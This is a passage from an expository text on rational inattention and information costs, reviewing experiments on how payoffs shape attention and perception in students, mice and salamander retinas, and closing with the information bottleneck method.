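In the first experiment, 28 students saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. In one version, they chose between a sure 50 points and an option *b*, which paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and clearly less if there were 49. In one variant, *b* paid 52 and 30, so hardly anyone would count the balls to gain at most two points. The other version added an option *c*, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made it worth finding out the number, and a student who found that there were 51 would do best to choose *b*.

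With 51 red balls on the screen, *b* was the best option and *c* paid nothing. Students chose *b* 28.3 per cent of the time when *c* was absent and 55.6 per cent when it was present, so adding *c* roughly doubled the share choosing *b*. With 49 red balls, the share hardly changed (4.8 per cent without *c* and 6.6 per cent with it).

This violates *monotonicity*, the property that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. If people always received the same signals, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones, so fixed attention cannot explain the result. Neither can tastes that vary at random from one round to the next, which many economic models of choice assume. Each of the four variants had only seven students, and the rise was not significant in the variant where *b* had already been popular. But 39 per cent of the students individually showed a significant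 violation of monotonicity.

### Raising the prize

In the second experiment, 52 students again had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. This time the prize was 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards $40, with 50 rounds at each level. Average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the lowest prize to 75 per cent at the highest. The averages satisfied both general conditions, and 81 per cent of the students showed no significant violation of either.

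That test is lenient because only significant violations count, so a student whose accuracy never changed would pass, as would many whose accuracy fell slightly. The rise in average accuracy is better evidence that attention follows payoffs. The balls looked the same at every prize, so the goal must have changed how much the students took in, which puts the effect at the encoder. They may have looked for longer or counted more carefully. Testing whether rewards also change sensory coding itself requires experiments that measure vision or record from the brain.

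The size of the rise does not fit a Shannon cost. The students' 67 per cent accuracy at 5 points means odds of a little over 2 to 1. Under a Shannon cost, a prize eight times as large should raise these odds to the eighth power, nearly 300 to 1, so at 40 points the students should have been right 99.7 per cent of the time. They were right 71 per cent of the time, according to the data that Dean and Neligh (2023) published and Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) tabulate in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. The accuracies at the lowest and highest prizes match those in the 2018 draft.

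Averages across students exaggerate the shortfall because some students guessed nearly every time and others counted nearly every time, so their accuracy could barely respond to the prize. But the shortfall also appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh compared pairs of prize levels for the same student and found that the response was significantly weaker than the rule predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons and significantly stronger in 8. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, predicts each student's accuracy at the highest prize from their accuracy at the lowest. By that measure, 44 per cent responded too weakly and 19 per cent too strongly. Caplin and Dean had already found weak responses in a similar experiment in 2013.

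An observer who used the Shannon rule to infer the stakes here would badly underestimate them. If the observer estimated λ from the 5-point rounds and then saw accuracy reach 75 per cent, they would conclude that the prize had risen by about half, when it was nineteen times as large.

The opposite assumption, that people have a fixed capacity and use all of it, also fails. With fixed capacity, accuracy in this task should be the same at every prize. Caplin and colleagues propose a general test of this assumption, that nobody should be able to earn more in one problem by using the information they gathered in another. For a prize of 5 points, the students won 3.34 points on average. They would have won 3.55 if they had looked as carefully as they did for 40 points, and they would have done so if looking more carefully took no extra effort.

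Caplin and colleagues reject fixed capacity for this experiment and for two other tasks, finding the most common shape on a screen and counting balls. They cannot reject it for a task in which people judged the size of an angle. The counting and angle data come from Dewan and Neligh (2020). Larger rewards often did not improve people's angle judgments, perhaps because looking harder at an angle soon stops helping. The same test rejects fixed capacity for a machine-learning system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. When researchers changed the loss function used to train the system, its predictions satisfied the two general conditions but varied in a way that a fixed set of learning strategies could not explain.

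In most of these tasks, people can take in more information when they gain more from it, but each additional bit seems to take more effort than the last.

### Changing the odds

The third experiment kept the prize at $10 and varied the prior, which was the probability that the screen showed 47 red balls rather than 53. The prior was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. The 54 students mostly took it into account. At most 2 per cent of them significantly violated the condition on actions when the prior was 0.75 or less, and 11 per cent did when it was 0.85.

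Under the Shannon rule, a student who was right 70 per cent of the time at even odds should stop looking once the prior exceeds 0.7. Between 33 and 46 per cent of the students who should have stopped, depending on the prior, always chose the more likely answer, compared with 3 to 14 per cent of those who should have kept looking. Students who kept looking should also have kept the same posteriors, and five of six comparisons showed no significant difference. The rule therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly but is wrong about many individual students, although some of these errors may be because some screens happened to be easier than others.

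These results are consistent with beliefs that follow Bayes's rule, and so with an allocation effect, but they do not exclude every inference effect. The condition on actions detects a distorted belief only if the distortion changes which option looks best. A student who felt 90 per cent sure when the evidence justified only 70 per cent would make the same choices and still satisfy the condition. Both right answers also paid the same, so students had no motive for wishful thinking about which state was true.

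### Sixty red balls and fifty-one

The last experiment directly tested the boldest prediction. Twenty-three students won $10 for correctly saying whether more than 50 balls were red. The number of red balls was drawn from a set of equally likely values around 50. The set had between 8 and 20 values, depending on the round, and the largest set ran from 41 to 60. Payoffs depended only on whether the number was above 50.

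The students made most of their mistakes close to the boundary of 50 balls. Each additional ball of distance from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, so they recognised 60 as more than half far more reliably than 51. This pattern is unsurprising, but it is inconsistent with a Shannon cost.

Dean and Neligh found no systematic departure from the Shannon prediction in an earlier version of the experiment, which used stimuli with no natural distance between them. The prediction's failure with balls therefore seems to come from vision, because some numbers of balls look more alike than others regardless of the payment for telling them apart.

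What a student knows about the screen thus depends on both the payoffs and how similar different numbers of red balls look. The payoffs determine where precision is useful, which here is between 50 and 51. If the prize had depended on there being more than 55 red balls, the mistakes would presumably have clustered around 55. The current payoffs don't change how similar nearby numbers look. The student makes more mistakes at 51 than at 60 because 51 is harder to tell apart from 50, not because getting 51 right matters less to them.

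### Costs that fit better

Theorists have proposed several ways to make the cost of information more realistic. The simplest keeps mutual information but raises it to a power, so each additional bit costs more than the last. In the experiment with different prizes, the best-fitting exponent is 4.23, which means taking in twice as much information costs about nineteen times as much. With a rising cost per bit, but not a constant one, an autopilot whose goals gave more weight to altitude would track its sideways position somewhat less closely.

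Another approach keeps the form of the Shannon cost, the expected fall in uncertainty, but replaces entropy with another measure of uncertainty. *Generalised entropy* adds a parameter that changes how quickly the cost grows as a person approaches certainty, and one value of the parameter gives Shannon's measure. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs*, a 2021 paper, also obtains a flexible response to incentives, but by assigning costs to the signals themselves.

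None of these changes helps with the case of 51 and 60 red balls. For that case, Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed *neighbourhood costs*. Their approach groups the states into overlapping neighbourhoods and assigns a cost to the information the agent gains within each one. Dean and Neligh used one neighbourhood containing all the states and a small one for each adjacent pair, such as 50 and 51.

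Suppose a student's chance of answering "more than half" rises from 30 to 70 per cent as the number of red balls increases. If the whole rise happens between 50 and 51 balls, the student's signal must distinguish sharply between those two numbers. If it happens in ten steps of 4 percentage points, telling each pair of neighbouring numbers apart takes very little information, because the information in a small difference grows roughly with its square. Summed over the pairs, the ten steps take about a tenth as much information as the single jump. The student therefore accepts mistakes near the boundary and makes fewer further away.

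Dean's lecture gives scores for each model on the data from the second and fourth experiments. Lower scores are better. A closer fit lowers the score, and extra parameters raise it.

| Cost | Different prizes | Different numbers of balls | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 379 | 485 | 1,689 |
| Neighbourhoods | 379 | 326 | 738 |
| Neighbourhoods, raised to a power | 55 | 334 | 447 |
| Neighbourhoods, generalised entropy | 56 | 334 | 421 |

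With only two states, neighbourhoods make no difference, so the first two models score the same on the experiment that varied the prizes. Explaining both experiments takes both kinds of repair, but each repair adds a parameter chosen to fix a known failure. The best parameter values also depend on the data, with the exponent falling from 4.23 to about 2 when the model has to fit both experiments. These estimates come from students looking at balls, and there is little reason yet to expect the same numbers elsewhere.

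A more basic objection is that a Shannon cost depends on what the agent believed beforehand as well as on how it investigates. The ice detector described earlier supplies 0.53 bits when the prior probability of ice is 50 per cent. When that probability is 1 per cent, it supplies only 0.025 bits, so the cost of using it would fall by more than 95 per cent even though the detector works the same way. *Experimental Cost of Information* (2022) shows that costs defined on beliefs are in many cases inconsistent with any model in which the cost is for the experiment the agent runs. Generalised entropy and neighbourhood costs are also defined on beliefs, so they have the same problem.

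### Reading applications

Employers and landlords often use the name at the top of an application to decide how carefully to read the rest. Dean's lecture presents a model of this by Vojtěch Bartoš, Michal Bauer, Julie Chytilová and Matějka. The decision-maker is uncertain of an applicant's quality and believes that one group is worse on average. After seeing which group the applicant belongs to, they choose how precise a signal of quality to get, then accept or reject the applicant. A more precise signal takes more effort, but that effort need not follow Shannon's formula.

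Reading an application is most useful when it might change the decision. Suppose an employer would reject the average applicant from either of two groups because good applicants are scarce. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its average is 0.5 below the hiring threshold in the better-regarded group and 1.5 below in the other. Learning an applicant's quality exactly is then worth 0.198 for the better-regarded group and 0.029 for the other, so the employer should put much more effort into the better-regarded group. A landlord who would accept the average applicant from either group should focus on the worse-regarded group instead if the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 above the threshold, because that group is closer to it.

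In both markets, the worse-regarded group would do better if both groups received equal attention. The employer overlooks some of the group's good applicants, and the landlord discovers more of its bad ones.

In *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš and his co-authors tested the model by sending out applications under different names and monitoring how much information the recipients looked up. Employers put less effort into inspecting résumés with minority names, while landlords sought more information about applicants with such names. The model predicts this reversal, which a general reluctance to deal with minorities would not explain. Hiring and letting also differ in other ways, so the comparison is less controlled than a laboratory one. And because the model works with almost any assumption about how much effort precision takes, the result can't be used to estimate the effort needed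 to acquire a bit of information.

Motive is also hard to infer from this behaviour. An employer who dislikes a group, and so gets a fixed amount less from hiring any of its members, will read its applications as carefully as one who has no dislike but believes the group is less able by that amount. Only the distance from the threshold matters, and it is the same for both employers.

### Do people buy the right amount of attention?

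An optimal agent knows how much effort attention takes and what more attention would gain. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested whether people know this about themselves, by offering them tools that make attention easier. Suppose a reminder raises someone's chance of completing a task from 50 to 80 per cent. Increasing the reward by a dollar should then make the reminder worth about 30 cents more to them. This holds however much effort attention takes, because someone already putting in the best amount gains almost nothing by adjusting it slightly.

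Bronchetti and colleagues ran experiments with planning tools, reminders and a task in which people judged equations in an image. In all the experiments, people wanted the help more when the reward was higher, but not by as much as they should have. Experience and feedback did not reliably correct this error.

This suggests another reason why students responded so weakly to larger prizes. Their costs may rise steeply, as in the repaired models, or they may misjudge their costs. We cannot tell these apart from choices alone, because someone who acts on a mistaken idea of their costs behaves like an optimal agent who really has those costs. Time pressure can also distort attention. *A check for rational inattention* (2024) finds that chess players depart further from rational inattention when they have less time, and that a simple intervention improves how they allocate their time.

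*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which people studied a grid knowing that they would later see another person's guess about it. Some expected a guess from a person with a high reward for accuracy, and others from a person with a low one. A guess made for a low reward is less reliable, so the theory requires people who expected one to study the grid more carefully. They did not, and neither the Shannon cost nor its generalisations based on expected changes in belief can account for this. One possible explanation is that people could not work through all the possibilities before deciding how hard to look. Another is that those who expected a highly paid partner had also done their practice rounds for the high reward, and may have kept trying hard in the main task out of habit.

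## Reward and the precision of sight in people and mice

Larger prizes led the students who judged red and blue balls to take in more, but we can't tell from their answers whether a prize can change how the eyes and brain encode what they see. If it can, the goal affects what an agent knows from the first stages of perception onwards. Otherwise, human senses are like the altimeter of fixed quality, and payoffs affect only how people use the readings.

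Researchers in Zurich tested this on people and mice. They tied rewards to the angle of striped patches on a screen and changed the rewards without changing how often each angle appeared.

### Frequency and the cost of mistakes

*Efficient coding*, the usual theory of how the senses use their limited resources, does not include payoffs. In this theory, a nervous system represents the world as accurately as it can by devoting most resources to the stimuli it meets most often. In natural scenes, for example, vertical and horizontal edges are more common than diagonal ones, and people judge their angles more precisely.

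In *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023) compare this rule with the best code for an animal that wants rewards. Suppose the animal has a limited number of distinguishable neural responses. It can't tell apart stimuli that produce the same response, and together those stimuli form a step. The animal can make the steps narrower in one part of the range only by making them wider elsewhere. Let *f*(*s*) be how often stimulus *s* occurs and *d*(*s*) the density of steps around *s*. The width of a step is then proportional to 1/*d*(*s*).

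The animal sees two stimuli and has to choose the larger. It makes mistakes only when both fall in the same step, and the chance of this around *s* is proportional to *f*(*s*)² times the width of the step. If every mistake costs the same, the expected loss is proportional to

∫ *f*(*s*)² / *d*(*s*) d*s*.

The best code places its steps so that an extra step would help equally anywhere, which gives the efficient-coding rule that *d*(*s*) is proportional to *f*(*s*).

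Now suppose the animal's reward is proportional to the stimulus it chooses. A mistake then loses only the difference between the two stimuli, and stimuli that share a wide step differ more on average. The width of the step therefore counts twice, and the expected loss is proportional to

∫ *f*(*s*)² / *d*(*s*)² d*s*.

The best density is now proportional to *f*(*s*)^(2/3), which is more even. With a fixed prize, wide steps among rare stimuli do little harm because few mistakes happen there. When the reward grows with the stimulus, those few mistakes also lose the most reward, so it is better to shift some precision from common stimuli to rare ones.

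Schaffner and colleagues write both solutions as a *power-law code*,

*J*(*s*) ∝ *k* *f*(*s*)^*q*.

Here *J* is the precision of the signal (one divided by the variance of its noise, if the noise is Gaussian), *k* is the amount of resources available, and *q* determines how closely precision follows frequency. Under a standard assumption about how the capacity limit works, *J* grows with the square of the density of steps, so the best *q* is 2 for accuracy and 4/3 for reward. In the experiments, vertical and horizontal patches were about 3.4 times as common as exact diagonals. A person would see the common angles with 11 times the precision of the diagonals if *q* were 2, and 5 times if *q* were 4/3.

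A low *q* is a goal trace, but we can infer little about the goal from it. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so someone who had to choose nearly vertical or horizontal patches, and earned more for them, should have the same *q* as someone who earned more for diagonals. If all stimuli were equally common, the two codes would be identical and there would be no trace.

The best code can be less precise for the most valuable stimuli than for others. Schaffner and colleagues simulate a case in which the reward is highest in the middle of the range, as it might be for the saltiness of food. The best code is then less precise around the peak than on either side of it, because stimuli near the peak all give nearly the same reward, so confusing them reduces the reward only slightly.

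The theory also fits old measurements of contrast-sensitive neurons in the blowfly's eye, which researchers regard as the first demonstration of efficient coding in an animal. The responses of six cells match the reward code better than the accuracy code, even though the theory has no free parameters. Schaffner and colleagues call this example anecdotal. They had to assume that higher contrast means better food for a blowfly, and the data come from only one environment, so the data can't show that the code changes with the goal.

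### Paying people for diagonals

On each round of the main task, people kept their eyes on a central cross while two striped patches appeared for 0.6 seconds, then said which patch was closer to the diagonal. Under one scheme, a correct choice earned a fixed 15 Swiss francs and a wrong one nothing. Under the other, pay depended on the angle of whichever patch they chose, from 1 franc for a vertical or horizontal patch to 46 francs for an exact diagonal. Schaffner and colleagues adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about three-quarters of the time. Median pay was almost the same under the two schemes, at 15.00 and 14.70 francs.

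Although pay was equal under the two schemes, someone who confused two patches 5 degrees apart lost 5 francs under the rising reward and 15 under the fixed prize. People might therefore have tried less hard under the rising reward, but that would have changed *k*, which affects every angle, and left *q* the same.

In the first experiment, 25 people trained under both schemes on different days. In the second, 61 people trained under one scheme each. With the fixed prize, accuracy did not change during training at any angle. With the rising reward, it improved more for patches near the diagonal than for those near vertical or horizontal. Schaffner and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this difference between the schemes, although their estimate of 1.46 with an error of 0.65 would normally imply about 0.01.

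They then fitted the power-law code to the choices. Between the first 200 rounds and the later ones, *q* fell by 0.29 under the rising reward, with an error of 0.15, while *k* did not change. By the end, *q* was 0.38 lower than under the fixed prize. The theory predicts a difference of 0.67 for people who have fully adapted, so by this measure the participants had made a little over half of the predicted adjustment.

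These choices could reflect a change in how people compared patches rather than how they saw them. Schaffner and colleagues therefore gave everyone a second task before and after training. A single patch appeared for 0.6 seconds to one side of the cross, and people then rotated another patch in the centre until it matched. Reward in this task did not depend on the angle, and people did not know they would repeat it after training.

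After training with the rising reward, people's settings became less variable near the diagonal and more variable near vertical and horizontal, as expected if *q* fell. Their settings did not change this way after training with the fixed prize. If training had simply made people better at seeing stripes, their settings should have become less variable at every angle.

The second experiment also tested where in the brain the change might occur. Early visual areas map the visual field, so a change there could affect only part of the screen. People trained with patches in either the upper two or the lower two of four locations, then matched patches in all four. After the rising reward, the exchange of precision appeared only in the locations they had trained in.

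The evidence for the matching task is weaker than this consistent pattern suggests. Schaffner and colleagues report, for each effect, the probability that it is really zero or in the opposite direction. This probability is 0.04 for the difference in variability between the schemes, for the restriction to trained locations, and for the difference between the two groups in that restriction. These probabilities are one-sided, so each corresponds to about 0.08 in the two-sided tests that most experimenters use. The three results also come partly from the same people, so they aren't independent. The change in *q* is similarly uncertain, at 0.03, and only the final difference in *q* between the schemes is clearly stronger, at 0.004.

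### The same question in mice

Mice can't follow instructions or guess what an experimenter hopes to find. In *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) trained seven mice to look at two striped gratings and turn a wheel to bring the more vertical one to the centre of the screen. A correct choice earned milkshake and a mistake earned nothing. Horizontal gratings were always more common than vertical ones, which matched the mouse's primary visual cortex, where recordings from about 20,000 neurons had shown that more cells are devoted to horizontal stripes.

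Each mouse worked under three reward schemes, for 20 to 50 sessions each. In one, every correct choice earned the same amount. In another, more vertical gratings earned more. In the third, more horizontal gratings earned more, but the mouse still had to choose the more vertical of the two to earn anything, so it had to pick the grating assigned the smaller reward.

Here a mistake loses the whole reward for the correct choice, not just the difference between two rewards. An optimal mouse should therefore see the more highly rewarded angles more precisely, which would reveal the direction of the reward as well as its presence. Grujic and colleagues calculated the best allocation for a mouse that maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for the energy its neurons use, which grows with the average precision of its senses. This is rational inattention with the penalty applied to precision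 instead of bits.

The mice behaved much as the calculation predicted. They were relatively more precise about whichever gratings earned more, near-vertical or near-horizontal. Under the fixed reward, their relative precision fell in between. This pattern also held when Grujic and colleagues fitted the precision at each angle freely, without assuming that the mice were optimal. For every mouse and every reward scheme, the optimal model fitted better than one with equal precision at all angles. A mouse that used the best allocation of precision for the wrong scheme would have lost roughly 10 to 20 per cent of its reward.

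Under all three schemes, the mice were less precise about the common, horizontal gratings than about the rare, vertical ones. This contradicts the simple frequency rule, that common stimuli should get the most precision. The optimal model predicts the result for an animal with noisy perception and noisy decisions. When readings are poor, a Bayesian's estimates shift towards the common angles, which makes other angles hard to distinguish, so extra precision helps more there. Noise in the later comparison also obscures fine distinctions at the ends of the range. The frequency rule assumes little noise of either kind. So to infer a mouse's rewards from its vision, an observer would have to know how noisy its decisions are as well as how often each angle appears.

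Rafael Polania is an author of both papers, so the mouse experiment is not a fully independent confirmation of the human one. The experiments also measure perception differently. Grujic and colleagues had only the animals' choices and relied on a model to separate noise in the senses from noise in the decision. They assumed that decision noise is the same for all gratings. But when vertical gratings earn more, a mouse that sees two nearly horizontal ones may notice that little milkshake is at stake and choose carelessly. With this model, they would attribute its mistakes to poor vision.

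### How a goal could retune the senses

A person can switch tasks in seconds, but the wiring of the eye and brain changes slowly. So if goals affect early vision, they most plausibly do so through feedback, in which brain areas closer to the decision adjust the sensitivity of sensory neurons.

Młynarski and Tkačik (2022), in *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation*, simulate such a system. Their model of the visual cortex has 512 neurons, each of which responds to one feature of an image. An observer in the model uses these responses to answer a question, such as whether the image contains a tree, where a target is, or whether the edges are mostly horizontal or vertical. The observer combines the responses with its existing beliefs to predict the likely next image. It then sets a threshold for each neuron, below which the neuron stays silent. It chooses the thresholds to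 minimise the neurons' total activity plus the expected gap between the beliefs it would form from the full responses and those it would form from the responses that remain.

Neurons that don't help to answer the current question therefore stop firing, and the model uses far less activity with little loss of accuracy. The observer still updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, so this is an allocation effect. Unlike in the linear controller, the best encoder depends on the agent's current beliefs as well as its task.

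The simulation has a task but no rewards. Grujic and colleagues suggest how rewards might affect sensory neurons. In their learning model, a mouse keeps a running estimate of how much reward goes with each angle, and feedback rescales the neurons to match. This model ends up with almost the same allocation as the optimal one and fits the choices equally well, so we can't tell from the choices whether mice learn this way, and Grujic and colleagues did not record from sensory neurons.

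Schaffner and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of people who imagined using the same objects for different survival goals, and found that activity patterns in early visual areas changed with the goal. They note that this supports the general idea but does not test the power-law code. The early layers of neural networks they trained on the diagonal task also changed with the reward scheme.

### Sight, judgement and memory

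Psychologists have debated since the 1940s whether desires change what people see. In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that many supposed effects of desire on sight are really effects on judgement, memory or attention. The experiments with striped patches address some parts of this objection better than others.

The matching task is fairly good evidence that the reward changed people's vision and not only their judgement. It rewarded no angle, so people had no reason to prefer one answer, and a habit of answering "diagonal" would have shifted their average setting without making their settings less variable. The effect also appeared only at the trained locations. If people who had trained with the rising reward had just adjusted the second patch more carefully whenever the first looked diagonal, they should have improved at all four locations. The mice did no matching task, so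 the evidence that their vision changed is weaker.

Memory is harder to rule out. The first patch had disappeared before people began to rotate the second, so some of the variability in their settings may come from forgetting.

Rational inattention is a theory of attention, so explaining the results by attention does not count against it. If the rising reward led people to attend more to diagonal stripes, their encoder changed with their payoffs. The attention explanation is a more serious objection to the claim that reward alters the earliest stages of vision, which the experiments support only indirectly.

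People can also see something better by moving their eyes towards it. Schaffner and colleagues tracked gaze and excluded 12 people who often looked away from the cross. They counted only movements of more than 4 degrees, and in the first experiment the patches were 5.7 degrees away, so people could have moved their eyes part of the way unnoticed. Such movements seem unlikely to explain the results, however, because they would have had to sharpen diagonal patches and blur vertical and horizontal ones, and only at the trained locations.

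### Paid to see a face

In the experiments so far, reward changed how precisely people and mice see, rather than which answer they lean towards. Experiments on *motivated seeing* test for a bias closer to wishful thinking, in which people lean towards seeing what they want to see.

In 2019, a Stanford-led group scanned the brains of 30 people as they looked at blends of a face and a scene and said which was stronger. A correct answer earned 10 cents. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet that it would contain more face or more scene, and the person won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 if it was wrong. The bet's outcome depended on the actual picture, so nobody could gain by giving a false answer. Yet people were more likely to report the category that would win them money, and those with the strongest bias earned the least. When an opponent made the bet, which reversed the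 payoffs, the bias reversed too.

Rational inattention does not predict this. Like the bonus for sunny weather described earlier, the bet changes how much each state is worth but not the value of knowing which state holds, so it should affect neither what people look for nor what they conclude. If people really saw more of a face in the same picture because they wanted to, that would be an inference effect.

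The Stanford group argued that some of the bias was perceptual. They used a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold for one of two answers. A person who is only readier to say "face" starts closer to the "face" threshold, while a person who sees more of a face accumulates evidence for it faster. The best-fitting model included both biases. Activity in visual areas was also biased towards the category people wanted, and more so in people whose answers were more biased. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* likewise concludes that motivation biases both perception and action, through separate brain systems.

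Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, disagree. They point out that a readiness to give one answer can grow during a trial, which would look like faster accumulation of evidence. To separate what people see from what they report, they asked 20 people to follow two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and say which was faster. Eye speed normally agrees closely with perceived speed. Half the people could earn 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot but only 1 cent for the second, and the other half had the opposite rewards. People's answers shifted strongly towards the better-paid dot, by 1.75 on the study's scale, while their eye movements shifted by only 0.04.

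An optimal agent would also shift its answers here. If one answer pays 10 cents and the other pays 1 cent, it should give the better-paid answer whenever that answer has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The bias in the reports could therefore come entirely from the controller, with no distortion of belief. But the eye movements varied a lot between people, and the data are compatible with a shift of up to about 1. A perceptual bias half as large as the bias in the answers is therefore still possible.

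Another explanation for the results with blended pictures, suggested by Wolf and colleagues, is that people who hope for a face may look at different parts of the picture. When 16 people viewed such pictures freely, their gaze moved towards the eyes of the face about a third of a second before they reported that the face had become dominant. In another experiment, 24 people viewed blends of a face and a house while looking at either the eyes or a feature of the house. They judged the face and house equally strong when the picture was 43 per cent face if they were looking at the eyes, and 49 per cent face if they were looking at the house. Where people look therefore affects what they see, but nobody in either experiment earned anything for seeing a face, so the experiments show only that gaze could have caused the Stanford group's results.

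The gaze explanation would not make the bias rational either. A Bayesian who looks mainly at the eyes would allow for the fact that this part of the picture contains a lot of face. If people look where they hope to find a face and then overestimate how much of the picture is face, they have failed to correct for where they looked. Their goal has then affected both the encoder and the inference, even if their visual system processed the light that reached it in the normal way.

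Wolf and colleagues also tested whether rewards make people see better, which bears more directly on the results with striped patches. Sixty people searched for faint digits in two places, one of which usually contained digits worth more points. They were slightly better at detecting digits in the higher-value place, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Their eyes also tended to land closer to that place, and after Wolf and colleagues accounted for this, the difference in detection disappeared.

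This seems to conflict with the finding that reward changed people's precision while their eyes stayed on a cross, but the tasks differed. When value depends on place, people can look at the valuable place and have little need to change anything else. In the experiments with striped patches, value depended on the angle, which people couldn't know before the patch appeared, and they had hundreds of rounds to adapt. People also choose what information to receive when they move their eyes, so the payoffs appear to have influenced the encoder in both cases.

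## What an information bottleneck keeps

Schaffner and colleagues fixed the early vision of artificial neural networks in place, retrained the rest of each network for a new reward, and looked at what was lost. Nobody can do this experiment on a person. The networks use a version of the *information bottleneck*, a method of compressing data that also shows where a goal has to enter to affect what an agent knows.

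### Choosing what is relevant

In Shannon's theory of lossy compression, an engineer must state in advance how bad each possible error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that this choice determines which features survive the compression, and that engineers often have no good basis for making it. For example, nobody can list the components of a sound wave that matter to a listener. But engineers often have a second variable that shows what matters, such as a recording's transcript if they want to recognise words, or the speaker's name if they want to recognise speakers.

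Call the input X, the compressed code T and this second variable, the *relevance variable*, Y. The encoder sees only X, so T can depend on Y only through X. The encoder consists of the probabilities *p*(*t*|*x*) of giving each input *x* each code *t*, and the method chooses them to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is how much information the code retains about the input, which compression should reduce. The second is how much information it carries about Y, and β sets how many bits about the input are worth retaining to gain one bit about Y. When β is zero, the best code treats all inputs alike, and as β grows, it distinguishes them more finely.

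Tishby and colleagues show that the best encoder has the form

*p*(*t*|*x*) = *p*(*t*) exp(−β *D*(*x*,*t*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and

*D*(*x*,*t*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) ln[*p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*(*y*|*t*)],

summed over the values of Y. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much worse someone would forecast Y from the code *t* than from the input *x* itself. Two inputs with the same implications for Y therefore get the same codes, however different they look. Tishby and colleagues did not choose this measure of error. It follows from the minimisation once they have chosen Y.

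The formula does not give the answer directly, because *p*(*t*) and *p*(*y*|*t*) depend on the encoder. In practice, a computer starts with a guess and updates the three distributions in turn until they stop changing.

### Four blocks

Suppose X is one of four equally likely blocks: a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball or a blue ball. Identifying the block takes 2 bits, one for colour and one for shape. When β is 2, four possible codes have the following scores, where lower is better.

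| What the code keeps | Y is colour | Y is shape | Y is both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −2 |

When Y is colour, for example, a code that keeps only colour retains 1 bit of the input and 1 bit about Y, so its score is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. Keeping shape as well would add a bit of input but no relevant information. So the best code keeps colour, shape or both depending on Y, even though the blocks are the same. Changing β cannot make the best code switch from colour to shape. If β falls below 1, the best code keeps nothing, whatever Y is.

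The effect of β is more gradual when the input predicts Y imperfectly. Suppose colour predicts whether a block is heavy with 90 per cent accuracy, shape predicts whether it is fragile with 70 per cent accuracy, and Y consists of both weight and fragility. Below a β of about 1.56, the best code still keeps nothing. At a β of 2, it records colour with an error rate of about 5 per cent. This takes 0.70 bits and preserves 0.41 of the 0.53 bits that colour carries about weight. The code keeps nothing about shape until β exceeds 6.25.

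Suppose a worker loses 10 for misjudging whether a block is fragile and 1 for misjudging whether it is heavy, and can learn either the colour or the shape. The expected loss is 5.1 after learning the colour and 3.5 after learning the shape, so a rationally inattentive worker would look at the shape. The bottleneck would still keep the colour, because colour is the better predictor.

### Where a goal can enter

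The best bottleneck encoder has the same form as the logit rule for rationally inattentive choices, with β in place of 1/λ and −*D* in place of the payoff. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, notes that researchers later connected the method with compression under *logarithmic loss*. Under this loss, a forecaster assigns a probability to each value of Y, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the value that occurs. The bottleneck therefore describes a rationally inattentive agent whose only goal is to forecast Y well by this measure. Any other agent's loss is the payoff it forgoes by acting on incomplete information, which may depend very little on how well it can forecast Y.

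If a designer represents the goal by making Y the right action, the encoder learns which action is best but not how much a mistake reduces the reward. In the experiments with striped patches, the right answer was the more diagonal patch under both reward schemes, so a bottleneck with that answer as Y would produce the same code for both. To get different codes, the designer would have to put the rewards into the loss.

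Compression alone doesn't leave a trace of an agent's goal in a code. The code has such a trace only if the goal affected the loss or the choice of Y, the variable the code is meant to predict. Even then, an observer could at best infer what the code is good for predicting or doing.

### Predicting the future without a goal

For an animal, one natural choice of Y is the future of what it sees. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, tested whether the retina keeps the most predictive part of its input. They placed a piece of salamander retina on an array of 252 electrodes and recorded from 53 ganglion cells, which send the retina's signals to the brain. They showed the retina a dark bar that moved as if on a spring, with friction and random kicks, so its motion was only partly predictable.

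The bar's current position and velocity contain everything its past reveals about its future, but a code with few bits has to favour one or the other. Palmer and colleagues compare two codes that each hold 0.42 bits about the past. The code that is more precise about position provides 0.40 bits about the bar's motion a sixtieth of a second later, while the one more precise about velocity provides only 0.18. The position code is better because of how the bar moves, and this advantage doesn't depend on the salamander's goals.

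To measure how much the cells' activity revealed about the future, Palmer and colleagues had to show the same futures repeatedly. They searched a very long simulated path for places where different pasts led to the same point, and produced 30 futures with 100 pasts each. If cells respond consistently just before a particular future, despite the different pasts, their activity carries information about that future. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. A code with this much information about the past can carry at most 0.097 bits about the future, according to the bottleneck calculation. The group reached 0.98 of this limit, with an error of 0.39. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group that came close to the limit.

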